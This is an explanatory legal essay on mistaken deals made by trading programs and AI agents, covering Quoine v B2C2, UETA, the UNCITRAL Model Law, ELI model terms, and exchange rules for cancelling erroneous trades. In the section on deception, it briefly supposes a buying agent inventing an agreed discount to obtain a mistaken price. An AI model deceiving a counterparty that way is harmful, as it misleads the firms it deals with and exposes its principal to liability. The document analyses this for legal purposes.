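The majority and Mance disagree about what people accept when they let a program trade for them. The majority thought people accept whatever the program does within its programmed limits, since they could have bargained for a chance to review the trades and did not. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and thought people accept the ordinary risks of a market but not the results of an obvious breakdown.

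Mance's view is closer to how the people involved behaved, since both firms treated the trades as a malfunction as soon as they saw them. It is easy to apply to a price 250 times too high on a market with public prices. It would be much harder to apply to a price twice the usual one, or to a product with no public price. Mance did not decide what should happen when a trader should have recognised the error but did not. If courts adopted his approach, well-advised traders might avoid sending emails like Boonen's.

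### Both tests applied to the sensor sale

Suppose an employee of the manufacturer typed $4.80 instead of $48, and the buyer's agent follows a fixed rule to order up to 1,000 sensors whenever the price is below $40. The manufacturer would avoid one of the problems Quoine faced, because a mistyped price is a mistake about a term of the contract, as it was with the printers. If the $4.80 came from a faulty data feed instead, the buyer could argue that the manufacturer was wrong only in assuming that its feed would work.

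Under the majority's test, the manufacturer would probably still lose. The buyer's programmer could say that low prices have innocent causes, such as a clearance sale. Nobody at the buyer saw the offer before the agent accepted it. The result would change if the programmer had told the agent to look for prices at a tenth of the list price and buy everything on offer, or if an employee had noticed the price and let the agent carry on.

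But proving that the buyer knew could hurt the third firm. A void contract generally gives the buyer no ownership to pass on, so the third firm might have to return its 400 sensors even though it did nothing wrong. Mance gave this risk to later buyers as a reason not to extend the common-law rule to algorithms.

Under Mance's test, the manufacturer would have a strong case. A reasonable sensor buyer would suspect that a 90% discount on a bulk order was a mistake, unless the manufacturer was known for clearance sales. The sale would be voidable, and the third firm could keep its sensors. But the resale might prevent a reversal, because Mance wrote that a court applying equity could refuse to set a trade aside if the program had already sold to an innocent buyer. In Quoine's case nobody argued that B2C2's resales prevented a reversal, so he did not have to decide how much they mattered. A court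 could order the buyer to return the 600 sensors it still has and pay for the rest. If any resale defeated the whole claim, a buyer could protect itself by programming its agent to resell immediately.

An American court might reach a similar result more directly. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, lets a party get out of a contract it made by serious mistake if the other side had "reason to know" of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Neither ground requires proof of what a programmer was thinking. But the rule does not protect a party that bore the risk of the mistake, and a buyer would argue that a firm bears that risk when it lets software set its prices.

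### Agents that nobody programmed line by line

The majority limited their test to deterministic programs, and the trial judge had expected the law to develop once a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". An agent built on a language model can respond differently when it receives the same offer twice. The engineers who trained the model did not know about the sensors, so asking what they believed about the price would be of little use.

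The majority did mention "the person running the algorithm", so a court might look instead at the firm that deployed the agent. That firm may have told the agent only to buy sensors cheaply, which doesn't prove the necessary knowledge. But if its staff later saw from their records that the agent often bought at obviously wrong prices, and left it running for that reason, they would have that knowledge for every later deal. This wouldn't help the first few sellers, whose deals were made before the staff noticed.

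A language-model agent may also leave evidence that B2C2's program could not. Its working notes might describe the $4.80 as a probable typing error just before it places the order. If a human purchasing agent had written that note, a court would normally treat the firm as having the same knowledge. Courts have not settled whether this rule applies to software, and the *Quoine* majority considered only what people knew.

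Giancaspro thinks the law of mistake will rarely help with agents that make their own choices. He imagines a coffee machine told to order only as much coffee as necessary, which orders twice the usual amount because it predicts a stressful holiday season. He calls this a bad decision rather than an error, which happens when faulty code goes beyond its instructions. The owner knew the machine would make its own choices, so a disappointed owner has made a wrong prediction about the future. He compares this to a Massachusetts case in which a developer bought waterfront land but failed to get the permits to build on it. The court upheld the sale because the developer had been wrong about what would happen, not about an existing fact. Giancaspro recommends purchase caps and contract terms that say who bears the loss.

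This is convincing when a principal complains about its own agent's judgement, for example if the buyer wanted 200 sensors and its agent ordered 1,000. It is less convincing when the other side could see that the offer was wrong. Giancaspro argues that it is not improper to benefit from a decision that the software was always capable of making. But employers know that their staff sometimes mistype prices, and the printer buyers still could not keep their bargain. His examples also mostly involve one program that both parties have agreed to be governed by, whereas in the sensor sale each firm chose only its own agent.

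The Law Commission, which advises the government on the law of England and Wales, is more optimistic. Its *Smart contracts* concludes that existing law can handle contracts written partly or wholly in code, if courts develop it gradually. Its main suggestion is to interpret such a contract by asking what a "reasonable coder" would take the code to instruct. In an example from the Commission's *Smart legal contracts* (2021), code is supposed to send Alice 10 ether from Bob every week, but after an unforeseen upgrade to the programming language it sends five. Alice would have no complaint if the code simply meant whatever it did, but the reasonable coder test lets her argue that Bob owes her the other five.

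A reasonable coder could not do this with a language model, because nobody can read its internal numbers as instructions. But language-model agents usually make deals in ordinary words, and the UK Supreme Court has a simpler rule for interpreting those. In a 2021 case, a taxpayer had entered a loss in the wrong box of a tax return and explained this in a text box that the tax authority's computers could not read. The court held that the return had to be read as a whole, because a document in ordinary language means the same whether a person or a machine reads it. By that reasoning, if the manufacturer's offer plainly described a protective cap, the buyer could not insist on sensors just because its agent had processed only the part number and price.

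A court that rules against what the code did must also order a remedy. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law* describes a Law Commission proposal under which a judge would order the parties to deploy new code that overrides the old. This suits a contract whose code is still making weekly payments. For a completed sale, a court is more likely to order the recipient to return the money.

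### Whether a program can be deceived

A false statement of fact that persuades someone to enter a contract is a misrepresentation, and it makes the contract voidable. The statement can concern the circumstances of a deal as well as its terms, and it can be a misrepresentation even if the person who made it honestly believed it. The misled party can usually rescind the contract unless it has since chosen to keep it, has waited too long, or can no longer return what it received. The rights of an innocent third-party buyer can also prevent rescission.

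If the buyer's agent had invented an agreed discount to get the $4.80 price, the buyer might argue that this wasn't deception, because nobody at the manufacturer read the claim or believed it. An English judge wrote in 1903 that to deceive is to induce a man to believe something false, and lawyers long took this to mean that nobody could deceive a machine.

English law has since moved away from that view. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can commit fraud by submitting a false statement to a device that responds without human involvement. A civil case a year later concerned a company that had used a discount meant for members of an airline pilots' union to sell Renault cars to non-members. Renault's computer had processed the orders automatically. The judge saw no reason in principle why a fraudulent misrepresentation could not be made to a machine, provided that the machine would have handled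 the transaction differently if given the correct information.

In 1986, Australia's High Court upheld the larceny conviction of a man who had closed his bank account and then withdrawn $200 from an offline cash machine. He argued that the bank had consented because it had programmed the machine to pay. The ruling is a problem for the view that "code is law", since the machine did exactly what its program permitted.

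The Renault test is harder to apply to a language model. With a fixed-rule program, an expert can enter the correct information and see what changes. But given the same information, a selling agent that uses a language model might refuse the discount in nine runs out of ten and grant it in the tenth. Some manipulation also involves no false statement, which is why the fraud charge over Mango Markets failed. If an agent agrees to a deal because of flattery or persistence, the seller would need a ground other than a false statement to undo it.

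### Decisions about AI systems so far

In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia issued the best-known decision about an AI system's statements, *Moffatt v Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, although another page of the same website ruled this out. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal member held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of it more than another. Air Canada had to pay him C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

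The Moffatt decision does not bind other courts, but a firm whose buying agent invented a discount would struggle to avoid its reasoning. The firm could not easily blame the agent, and Moffatt did not have to prove that anyone at Air Canada meant to mislead him. But he was a person who read the statement and relied on it, so the tribunal did not have to consider whether a machine can be misled. He also received compensation and did not ask to undo the ticket purchase.

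No court appears to have ruled yet on a mistaken deal between two language-model agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 in the most prominent lawsuit over a shopping agent, but that case is about whether the agent may enter Amazon's site, not about a mistaken purchase. The Singapore Court of Appeal majority suggested that legislatures might be better placed to make any fundamental change to the law. The UN's trade-law commission has since offered legislatures a model law that includes a rule on unexpected actions by automated systems.

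## Statutes and model terms for unexpected machine actions

A court can apply the law of mistake to a trading program only after somebody has lost money and sued. Some lawyers would prefer a written rule for machine errors, so that firms know before they deploy their agents which deals will bind them. Existing law also varies between countries. Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that this makes AI harder to use in cross-border trade, because countries differ on whether a declaration generated by software is legally valid.

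### The American statute

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model statute from 1999. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted it. One of its drafters' examples is a computer that orders goods when it receives inventory information. Business software had about that much independence at the time.

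Section 14 allows two programs to make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* repeats this phrase exactly. The drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Section 9 treats what a firm's software does as the firm's own act. The manufacturer in the sensor sale therefore could not escape the $4.80 price just because no employee had approved it.

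Section 10 deals with errors, and its most generous rule protects individuals. Suppose a shopper wants one lamp but types 11 into a website's order form. The shopper can undo the order if the site offered no chance to prevent or correct the error, such as a confirmation screen. The shopper must also tell the seller promptly after discovering the error, take reasonable steps to return the lamps, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller's terms cannot remove this right. The rule would rarely help with a mistaken purchase of data, because the buyer may already have benefited just by getting access to it.

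This rule covers only errors that a person makes when dealing with someone else's software. The drafters called an error by the software a "system error" and left it to other rules. A shopper whose own buying agent orders 11 lamps therefore seems to lose the protection. This is odd because the shopper had less chance to catch the error than someone filling in the form by hand.

Two firms that both use agents can rely on a narrower rule. If they agreed on a security procedure to detect errors and only one of them followed it, that firm can avoid the effect of any error the other would have caught by following it too. Suppose the manufacturer's agent attaches a total to every offer, and the buyer's agent is supposed to check the total against the price and quantity. A transmission fault changes the price per sensor from $48 to $4.80, but the total for 1,000 sensors is still $48,000. If the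 buyer's agent skipped the check, the manufacturer could get out of the sale. If an employee had instead typed $4.80 into the price list, the total would have been $4,800 and the check would not have caught the error.

The ordinary law of mistake governs all other errors. The firms cannot contract out of it, although it gives weight to a contract that puts the risk on one side. For most deals between two agents, the Act confirms that there is a contract but gives the manufacturer little other help. An American court would still have to apply the "reason to know" test, and neither section settles whose knowledge counts when nobody was watching, or whether the agent's own notes count.

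### The UN's two-part test

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which legislatures can copy or adapt. The model law covers any computer system that can act without a person reviewing each action. It expressly includes non-deterministic systems, whose treatment the majority in *Quoine v B2C2* left undecided.

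Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action counts as the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that this should be the person with the strongest link to the action. A court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person does not need to have known about the particular action. A firm that rents its agent from a supplier would therefore usually be responsible to its trading partner for what the agent does, but it could still bring a claim against the supplier.

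This link holds even when the result is unexpected. If the manufacturer's agent offers sensors at $4.80, the offer is the manufacturer's, whether or not its staff expected it. But article 7 leaves the legal consequences of the offer to other rules, including article 8.

Under article 8, the buyer cannot rely on an action by the manufacturer's agent if both of these conditions hold:

- The manufacturer could not reasonably have expected the action.
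- The buyer knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it.

To decide the first condition, a court would consider what a firm in the manufacturer's position could reasonably have expected when the agent acted, not what the manufacturer actually expected. It would take into account the type of deal, the customs of the trade and perhaps what the manufacturer had been told about the system. According to UNCITRAL, the drafters had in mind results that, if known from the outset, would have made the party refuse the contract or accept it only on fundamentally different terms.

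In one version of the sensor sale, the price list shows $48 but the selling agent writes $4.80. The manufacturer would never have agreed to that price, and the buyer should have suspected an error, as under Lord Mance's test in *Quoine*. Article 8 would therefore probably stop the buyer from enforcing the sale, without a court having to ask what the buyer's programmer was thinking.

The buyer could reply that the manufacturer chose to let a language model quote prices and knew that such models sometimes get figures wrong. The strength of this reply depends on how a court describes the action. Few firms would expect their agent to offer this product at this price, but any informed firm expects some errors. If a general awareness of errors defeated a claim, article 8 would mostly protect firms that knew little about their own software.

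The buyer could also point out that nobody at the firm saw the offer. UNCITRAL's standard is what a reasonable person in the buyer's situation would have known, and a firm whose agent makes 10,000 purchases a night could argue that such a person sees none of them. Under that reading, article 8 would rarely apply when both sides are automated, so a court would more likely consider what somebody looking at the offer would have thought. But the text doesn't require this. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to establish a user's state of mind, possibly from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was deployed. It left the matter to judges, partly because legal systems' requirements for knowledge and intention vary so much.

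A typing error might be harder to fit under article 8 than a malfunction. UNCITRAL's guide excludes input errors by a person interacting with an automated system, because an earlier UN convention covers them. But the convention's rule is meant for someone who mistypes a message to another party's system. If an employee types $4.80 into the manufacturer's own price list, neither text may cover the error. Article 8 itself contains no such exclusion, so a court might apply it anyway.

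Article 8 also works better before delivery than after. If the sensors are still in the warehouse, the buyer could not claim that it has a contract at $4.80, or that the manufacturer broke one by not delivering them. But the article has no rules for returning goods and money that have already changed hands, or for protecting a third firm that has bought 400 of the sensors, so national law governs both questions.

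### Why article 8 is optional

UNCITRAL put article 8 in square brackets, so a country can enact the rest of the Model Law without it. The prevailing view among the drafters was that existing law could deal with unexpected results, and that a special rule might interfere with basic concepts of national law and established trade practice. Others thought some countries would find the rule useful, so UNCITRAL kept it as an option.

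Article 8 also departs from UNCITRAL's usual principle that the same law should apply whichever medium people use to make a contract. If a salesperson at the manufacturer emailed a quote of $4.80, only the ordinary law of mistake would apply, but if an agent sent the same quote, the manufacturer could also rely on Article 8. This difference seems hard to justify when the buyer could have spotted the error equally well in both cases. The best justification is probably that more can go wrong with an automated system for reasons outside its user's control, a point UNCITRAL makes in the guide.

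The parties can agree not to apply article 8, and the article leaves in place any rules they have already accepted. UNCITRAL gives the example of an algorithmic trading platform whose rules provide for reversing erroneous transactions. An exchange could therefore keep cancelling trades by its own formula in a country that enacted the article. A marketplace could also declare all deals final, and a manufacturer that accepted its terms could lose the protection of article 8.

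The UN General Assembly recommended the Model Law to all states in December 2024, but no country appears to have enacted it yet. The overview of enactments published in September by UNCITRAL (2026) has columns for its earlier model laws but none for this one. The Commonwealth has drafted a model law on digital trade to help its members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, according to *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* in the legal magazine Slaw.

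### Model terms for business contracts

Firms can write similar rules into their contracts without waiting for a legislature. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and academics, is working with UNCITRAL on model terms for this. The current draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), is the seventh version and dates from May 28. The institute's governing bodies have not approved it, and the project runs until March 2027, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

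Two firms that trade regularly could put the terms in a framework agreement, which sets the rules for their later deals. A marketplace could put them in its conditions of use, so that they apply between users who have never dealt with each other.

As under article 7, each firm normally bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The main exception is for an "unexpected outcome", and the draft has three definitions for firms to choose from:

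- **Contract limits:** an action outside the parameters or purposes that the contract sets for the system.
- **Reasonable expectation:** an action that it was not reasonable for the parties to expect, given the nature of the system and its purposes under the contract.
- **User's settings:** an action that deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract.

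Suppose the manufacturer and the buyer have a framework agreement that lets their agents trade sensors at $40 to $60 each, in orders of up to 2,000. The manufacturer tells its agent to follow the price list but forgets to give it the $40 minimum. The table shows how each definition might treat three errors.

| Error | Contract limits | Reasonable expectation | User's settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
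| Employee types $4.80 into the price list and the selling agent copies it | Unexpected | Arguable | Not unexpected |
| Price list shows $48 but the selling agent writes $4.80 | Unexpected | Probably unexpected | Unexpected |
| Buyer asks its agent for 200 sensors and the agent orders 1,000 at $48 | Not unexpected | Arguable | Unexpected |

The typing error is not unexpected under the user's settings because the agent followed the manufacturer's instructions. If the manufacturer had entered the $40 minimum, an offer at $4.80 would have been a deviation. The draft also requires firms to set up their agents in line with the contract, so forgetting the minimum could put the manufacturer in breach.

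The last row shows a large difference from the Model Law. The manufacturer has received an ordinary order at its ordinary price and cannot see the buyer's instructions, so it has no way of knowing that the buyer wanted only 200 sensors. Under article 8 it could hold the buyer to the order. The model terms are supposed to reflect the Model Law, but they do not require that the other side knew or should have known of the problem, so the user's-settings definition could release the buyer from the order. Firms that choose this definition would do well to add the missing condition. The reasonable-expectation definition comes closer to including it, because it refers to what was reasonable for both parties to expect.

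### Four possible effects

The draft also has four options for what an unexpected outcome does to a deal. Under the simplest, the firm whose agent produced the outcome is not bound by it. The manufacturer would not have to do anything to escape the $4.80 sale, but it would also face no deadline, so the buyer might not find out for months that the sale was unenforceable.

Another option requires the firm to object promptly, so that both firms can review what happened. This option has its own reasonableness test and needs no separate definition of an unexpected outcome. The firm can get out of the deal only if the other side agrees. In the sensor sale, the buyer would give up a $40,000 gain by agreeing, which it might do for a supplier it depends on but probably not for a stranger. The manufacturer could ask the buyer to undo the sale even without such a term.

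The third option also lets a firm keep an unexpected result. The firm is not bound, but it must promptly notify the other side whether it rejects or accepts the result. The buyer whose agent ordered 1,000 sensors, for example, might find that it could use them all. But the term invites abuse, because a firm could base its choice on how the market moves. If the market price rose from $48 to $55 before the deadline, the buyer could keep the order and gain $7,000, and if the price fell, it could reject the order. The term also leaves unclear what happens if the firm gives neither kind of notice.

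The last option fills that gap, because a firm that doesn't promptly reject an unexpected result is bound by it. This is probably the most workable of the four between firms that don't know each other well, since a firm can reject a result without the other side's agreement, and the result becomes final if it doesn't do so in time.

None of the options that require notice defines "prompt". If the manufacturer's staff found the $4.80 sale at nine the next morning and wrote to the buyer at once, most people would call that prompt, but the buyer's agent would have resold the 400 sensors many hours earlier. Firms could set a deadline in minutes instead, but they would then need software that can detect the error and send the notice, and software that can detect the error might have stopped the offer.

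### Limits of the model terms

The terms bind only the parties that agree to them. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner acknowledge that their attribution rule would not affect third parties' interests. If the manufacturer rejects the $4.80 sale, the terms do not settle whether the third firm can keep its 400 sensors or what the buyer owes for them.

A marketplace could bring all three firms under the same terms, but the buyer could still lose $3,200, just as it would if a marketplace cancelled only the first sale. The buyer's agent meant to resell the sensors at $40, so the resale was not unexpected and would stand, even though the purchase that supplied it would not stand. The terms would also need a rule for linked deals.

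They also assume that the two sides have an earlier agreement. Agents that find each other through an open protocol such as x402 may have none, and have little time to negotiate one over a payment of a tenth of a cent.

A more basic objection is that "unexpected" has no agreed definition. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner call defining it one of the most challenging aspects of automated contracting. The broadest interpretation they describe includes serious malfunctions, defects, outside interference and errors of any kind. The narrowest covers only actions that result from a system's ability to learn and that cannot be attributed to a defect, failure or error. If faulty code moved the decimal point in the sensor price, the result would be unexpected only under the broad interpretation.

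A choice of definitions helps two firms agree on a meaning, but it reduces the uniformity that a model text is supposed to provide. A manufacturer with fifty customers might have to keep track of three meanings of the same word. However, the firms can choose a test that suits their trade. For standard goods such as sensors, a price range in the contract is much easier to apply than a judgement about reasonable expectations, and an agent can check an offer against it before accepting. A price range is less useful for a custom product, where the agents may be negotiating because nobody knows the right price.

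### The European Commission's approach

In August 2025, the European Commission's options included bringing the UN Model Law into EU law or relying on voluntary recommendations and model clauses, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*. By October, the voluntary approach had broad support, and businesses and other interested groups were urging caution about binding rules, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission eyes expert group for model terms in AI-powered contracts* (2025).

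The Commission has since followed the voluntary route. In April 2026 it invited applications for an expert group, which the European Commission's *Expert group on AI contracting* (2026) describes as a forum for academics and practitioners to give practical feedback. The group began work in July and is helping the Commission write model contract terms and guidance on choosing an AI contracting system, neither of which is finished. The Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts* announces two webinars for December 9 and 10, where businesses and lawyers can suggest which problems the terms should address. Speakers from the European Law Institute will lead the first, so the institute's draft may well influence the Commission's terms.

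Voluntary terms make more sense for firms that can negotiate than for consumers, who usually have to accept whatever terms a shop or platform offers. The institute's business terms would also need changes before being used with consumers, because EU law restricts unfair terms in consumer contracts. In April 2025, the institute adopted separate model rules for consumers who use AI "digital assistants" (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). These rules are broader than the UN Model Law because they also cover the contract under which a consumer gets the assistant, but they too have no legal force unless a legislature adopts them.

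EU rules currently provide little guidance on how a consumer, a trader and the agent's provider should share the loss when an AI agent buys the wrong product, according to the think tank CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*. CERRE wanted policymakers to use the planned Digital Fairness Act to clarify whether contracts made through agents are valid and how consumer law applies to them. The Commission proposed the Act on November 11, 2026, to replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) published their first assessment, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the same day. It left open whether the proposal would give consumers a high level of protection when AI agents are involved.

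## How exchanges cancel erroneous trades

Someone who wants to undo a deal under the law of mistake usually has to prove what the other side knew. American stock exchanges mostly avoid needing that proof by comparing the price of a disputed trade with the market price at the time. If the gap is large enough, an exchange official voids the trade, even when the other side is innocent. Traders call this busting a trade.

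The main advantages of this method are speed and predictability. Almost three years passed between B2C2's trades and the final judgment on what its programmer had believed, whereas an exchange can measure a price gap in seconds. A formula works just as well when no person on either side saw the trade. Traders can also calculate beforehand which of their trades are at risk. Traders on the London Metal Exchange couldn't do this in 2022, when the exchange cancelled a morning's nickel trades on its own judgement. But a formula can also produce unfair results. It can cancel a bargain that the seller offered on purpose and then regretted, and it can leave a trade in place when the buyer knew that the seller had made a mistake.

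### From complaint to cancellation

The *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC* define a trade as "clearly erroneous" if it has an obvious error in a term such as the price, the number of shares or the identity of the security. NYSE gave the rule its current structure in September 2022. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* applies a very similar test to trades that brokers make away from the exchanges. TXSE (2026), the new Texas Stock Exchange, announced the same test in July.

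Suppose that before regular trading opens at 9:30, a broker's employee means to sell shares at $48 but types $40, and another firm's program buys them. The official starts with a reference price, normally the stock's last sale on any US market before the disputed trade. If that was $48, the broker sold at almost 17% below the reference price. The official then compares this gap with a published threshold.

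| Reference price or event | Early trading | Regular hours, for securities without price bands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $25 | 20% | 10% |
| $25.01 to $50 | 10% | 5% |
| Above $50 | 6% | 3% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

The threshold for a $48 stock in early trading is 10%, so the $40 sale is clearly erroneous. A sale at $44 would stand, because it is only about 8% below the reference price.

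The broker has to request a review in writing within 30 minutes of the trade and explain why it thinks the trade was an error. NYSE generally notifies the other side within another 30 minutes. The official usually rules within 30 minutes of the complaint, and always before regular trading starts on the next trading day. If the trade is void, NYSE removes it from the public record of prices.

The official has some discretion. When a case involves fewer than five securities, the official can also consider facts such as a system failure, news about the company or a recent stock split. If the price was off by more than three times the threshold, the official can accept a request up to an hour after the trade. The official can also start a review without waiting for a complaint.

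Either side can appeal within 30 minutes of learning the result. The appeal panel consists of the exchange's chief regulatory officer, or a stand-in, and representatives of two member firms with no connection to the trade. It generally rules the same day, and a firm that appeals and loses pays $500. The firms can still take their dispute to arbitration. But if several exchanges rule together on many trades, nobody can appeal, because traders need to know immediately which trades count.

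The 30% threshold for large events is probably sensible. When the prices of 20 securities move sharply within five minutes, the cause may be real news, and a 10% threshold could lead exchanges to cancel thousands of genuine trades. In these events the exchanges also agree on a reference price from before the sharp moves began, since the last sale price may also be wrong.

### The flash crash of 2010

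The exchanges adopted this approach to large events after May 6, 2010, when they had no fixed threshold. That afternoon, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. In some securities, nearly all the serious buyers withdrew, and sell orders reached "stub quotes". These are offers to buy at prices such as one cent. Trading firms post them to meet a formal duty to quote and never expect anyone to accept them. B2C2's fallback price worked similarly. The best offer to buy shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds.

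As the markets closed on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, exchange officials agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% away from the last one at or before 2:40. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled 20,761 trades that day, 18,251 of them from those 20 minutes. The cancellations affected 326 securities, and the shares involved were worth $212.4 million at their 2:40 prices.

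The exchanges chose the 60% threshold after they had seen the prices. For isolated errors in one or a few securities, they typically used thresholds of 10% to 20%. If a stock had been trading at $40 at 2:40, the exchanges cancelled a sale at $16 but let a sale at $16.01 stand, so that seller lost almost $24 a share.

Many sales at steep discounts did not meet this threshold. In exchange-traded funds alone (investment funds whose shares trade like stocks), 21,661 trades took place at prices 10% to 60% below the 2:40 price, and almost all of them stood. Only about 11,000 took place at larger discounts. Shares in Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, fell by 36% to $39.37, and none of the sales on the way down qualified for cancellation.

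Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* that the agency had received numerous complaints from investors who had used stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level. These orders had sold some investors' shares during the collapse, and the same shares closed the day at much higher prices. Cancellation also hurt some buyers, who had risked their money when others were selling and lost their profit when the exchanges cancelled their purchases.

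A trader who had bought shares at a cancelled price and already resold them was in a worse position, because the resale could stand even though the purchase was cancelled. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators' final findings, in which trading firms said this risk was one factor in deciding whether to keep trading. Some firms then withdrew. The risk of cancellation may therefore have contributed to the shortage of buyers that made the prices so bad.

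If the exchanges had set the threshold at 30%, they would also have cancelled the lowest sales of Procter & Gamble. In September 2010, the SEC approved rules that left them much less room to choose a threshold after the trades had happened. With a fixed threshold, exchanges may still cancel one sale and let another stand when the prices differ by a cent, but both sellers can know the threshold before they trade.

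### Blocking bad prices in advance

The exchanges also began preventing most of these trades. Since 2013, a system called limit up-limit down has kept US stock trades within price bands during regular hours. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), two data processors average each stock's price over the previous five minutes, then add and subtract a percentage to get the upper and lower bands. For stocks that closed above $3 on the previous day, the percentage is 5% for large companies and 10% for most others. If a large company's shares have averaged $25, they can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. A seller who types $2.50 instead of $25 gets the best prices buyers are offering within the bands, and loses about 5% at most.

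The bands have to let a price move further when the news justifies it. If sellers' lowest asking price falls to the lower band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. The same happens if buyers' highest bid rises to the upper band. Traders can use the pause to check whether real news is behind the move. There were 10,763 pauses in 2025, or about 43 per trading day, 22% more than in 2024. Roughly nine times out of ten when a price reached a band, it moved off within the 15 seconds and trading didn't pause.

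By 2022, NYSE trusted the bands enough to give up most cancellations in regular hours. It argued in the Federal Register (2022) that preventing a bad trade protects investors better than reviewing it afterwards, and that traders should be able to rely on any trade within the bands. It kept reviews for early trading, which had no bands, and for securities the bands did not cover, such as warrants. It also kept them for a few failures in regular hours, including missing bands, trades during an official halt, and a badly wrong reference price after an event such as a stock split.

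The exchanges wrote in a 2026 letter about the LULD Plan that the bands had reduced the harm from sudden price moves and erroneous trades. They have an interest in saying so, but NYSE's decision to give up most of its reviews is better evidence. The main drawback is that a mistake within the bands is final. A firm that sells $100 million of shares at 4% below the market price loses $4 million and cannot ask for a review.

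### The opening failure of January 24, 2023

Four months after NYSE filed this change, a fault in its systems left thousands of stocks without proper bands. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) traces the fault to the previous evening, when staff used a backup trading system for maintenance. They then sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off, so the backup kept running. Overnight it sent empty price quotes for 2,824 of the 3,421 stocks listed on NYSE. The main system later received these quotes and treated them as a sign that the morning's opening auctions had already taken place.

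The opening auction combines the waiting orders into one price, and the first price bands of the day surround that price. At 9:30 the main system skipped the auctions and began ordinary trading, so the price of the first trade in each stock, whatever it was, became the reference price for its bands. In 84 stocks these bands were so far from the real market that trading paused almost immediately. Some other trades went through before any bands had arrived, and one company's share price swung by more than 27% within milliseconds.

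At 9:48, NYSE announced that all its systems were working. Its staff discovered the missing auctions at about 10:09, and at 10:53 they still did not know how many stocks were affected.

NYSE then cancelled trades without waiting for requests. According to its statement, reprinted in Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023), a trade qualified if it took place after 9:30 but before the bands arrived, and if its price was further from the reference price than the bands would have allowed. For stocks above $3, that limit was generally 5% or 10%. About 4,341 trades in 251 stocks met both conditions. NYSE processed most of the cancellations the same day and planned to finish the rest the next day. It also marked about 1,369 trades as aberrant so that they would not count towards a stock's high or low for the day.

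Unlike in 2010, the exchange had the percentages ready and only had to apply them. But it still took hours to settle trades that had happened in less than a second, partly because nobody knew at first that anything had gone wrong. The threshold was also much lower, so even a fairly small error could lead to a cancellation.

Traders who had reacted to the cancelled trades bore some of the losses. Traders often buy or sell something else automatically after a trade, according to Gary DeWaal, a lawyer quoted in Katten's *Bloomberg Speaks With Gary DeWaal on NYSE Glitch Implications*. When an exchange cancels the first trade, they are stuck with the second, which no longer makes sense. The outcome could also depend on the exchange. MIAX Pearl, another exchange, reviewed its own trades from the same period and let them all stand, with no right of appeal, according to Mondo Visione's *MIAX Pearl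 Equities Clearly Erroneous Execution Review Of Multiple Trades* (2023).

NYSE eventually paid more than $5.77 million to member firms that claimed trading losses. In March 2026, it also agreed to pay the SEC a $9 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. An exchange can use a formula to choose which trades to cancel without finding fault, but the formula doesn't determine who should pay for the losses that remain. NYSE was the obvious candidate in this case because it had caused the problem and could afford to pay.

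### Bands for overnight trading

Exchanges are extending their rules on erroneous trades to overnight hours, when there are fewer buyers and sellers and a careless order can move prices much further. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) approved Nasdaq's plan to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week, and Nasdaq will apply its "clearly erroneous" rules during the night session. New price bands are due to start on December 6, 2026, and will cover all US trading venues that operate between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m.

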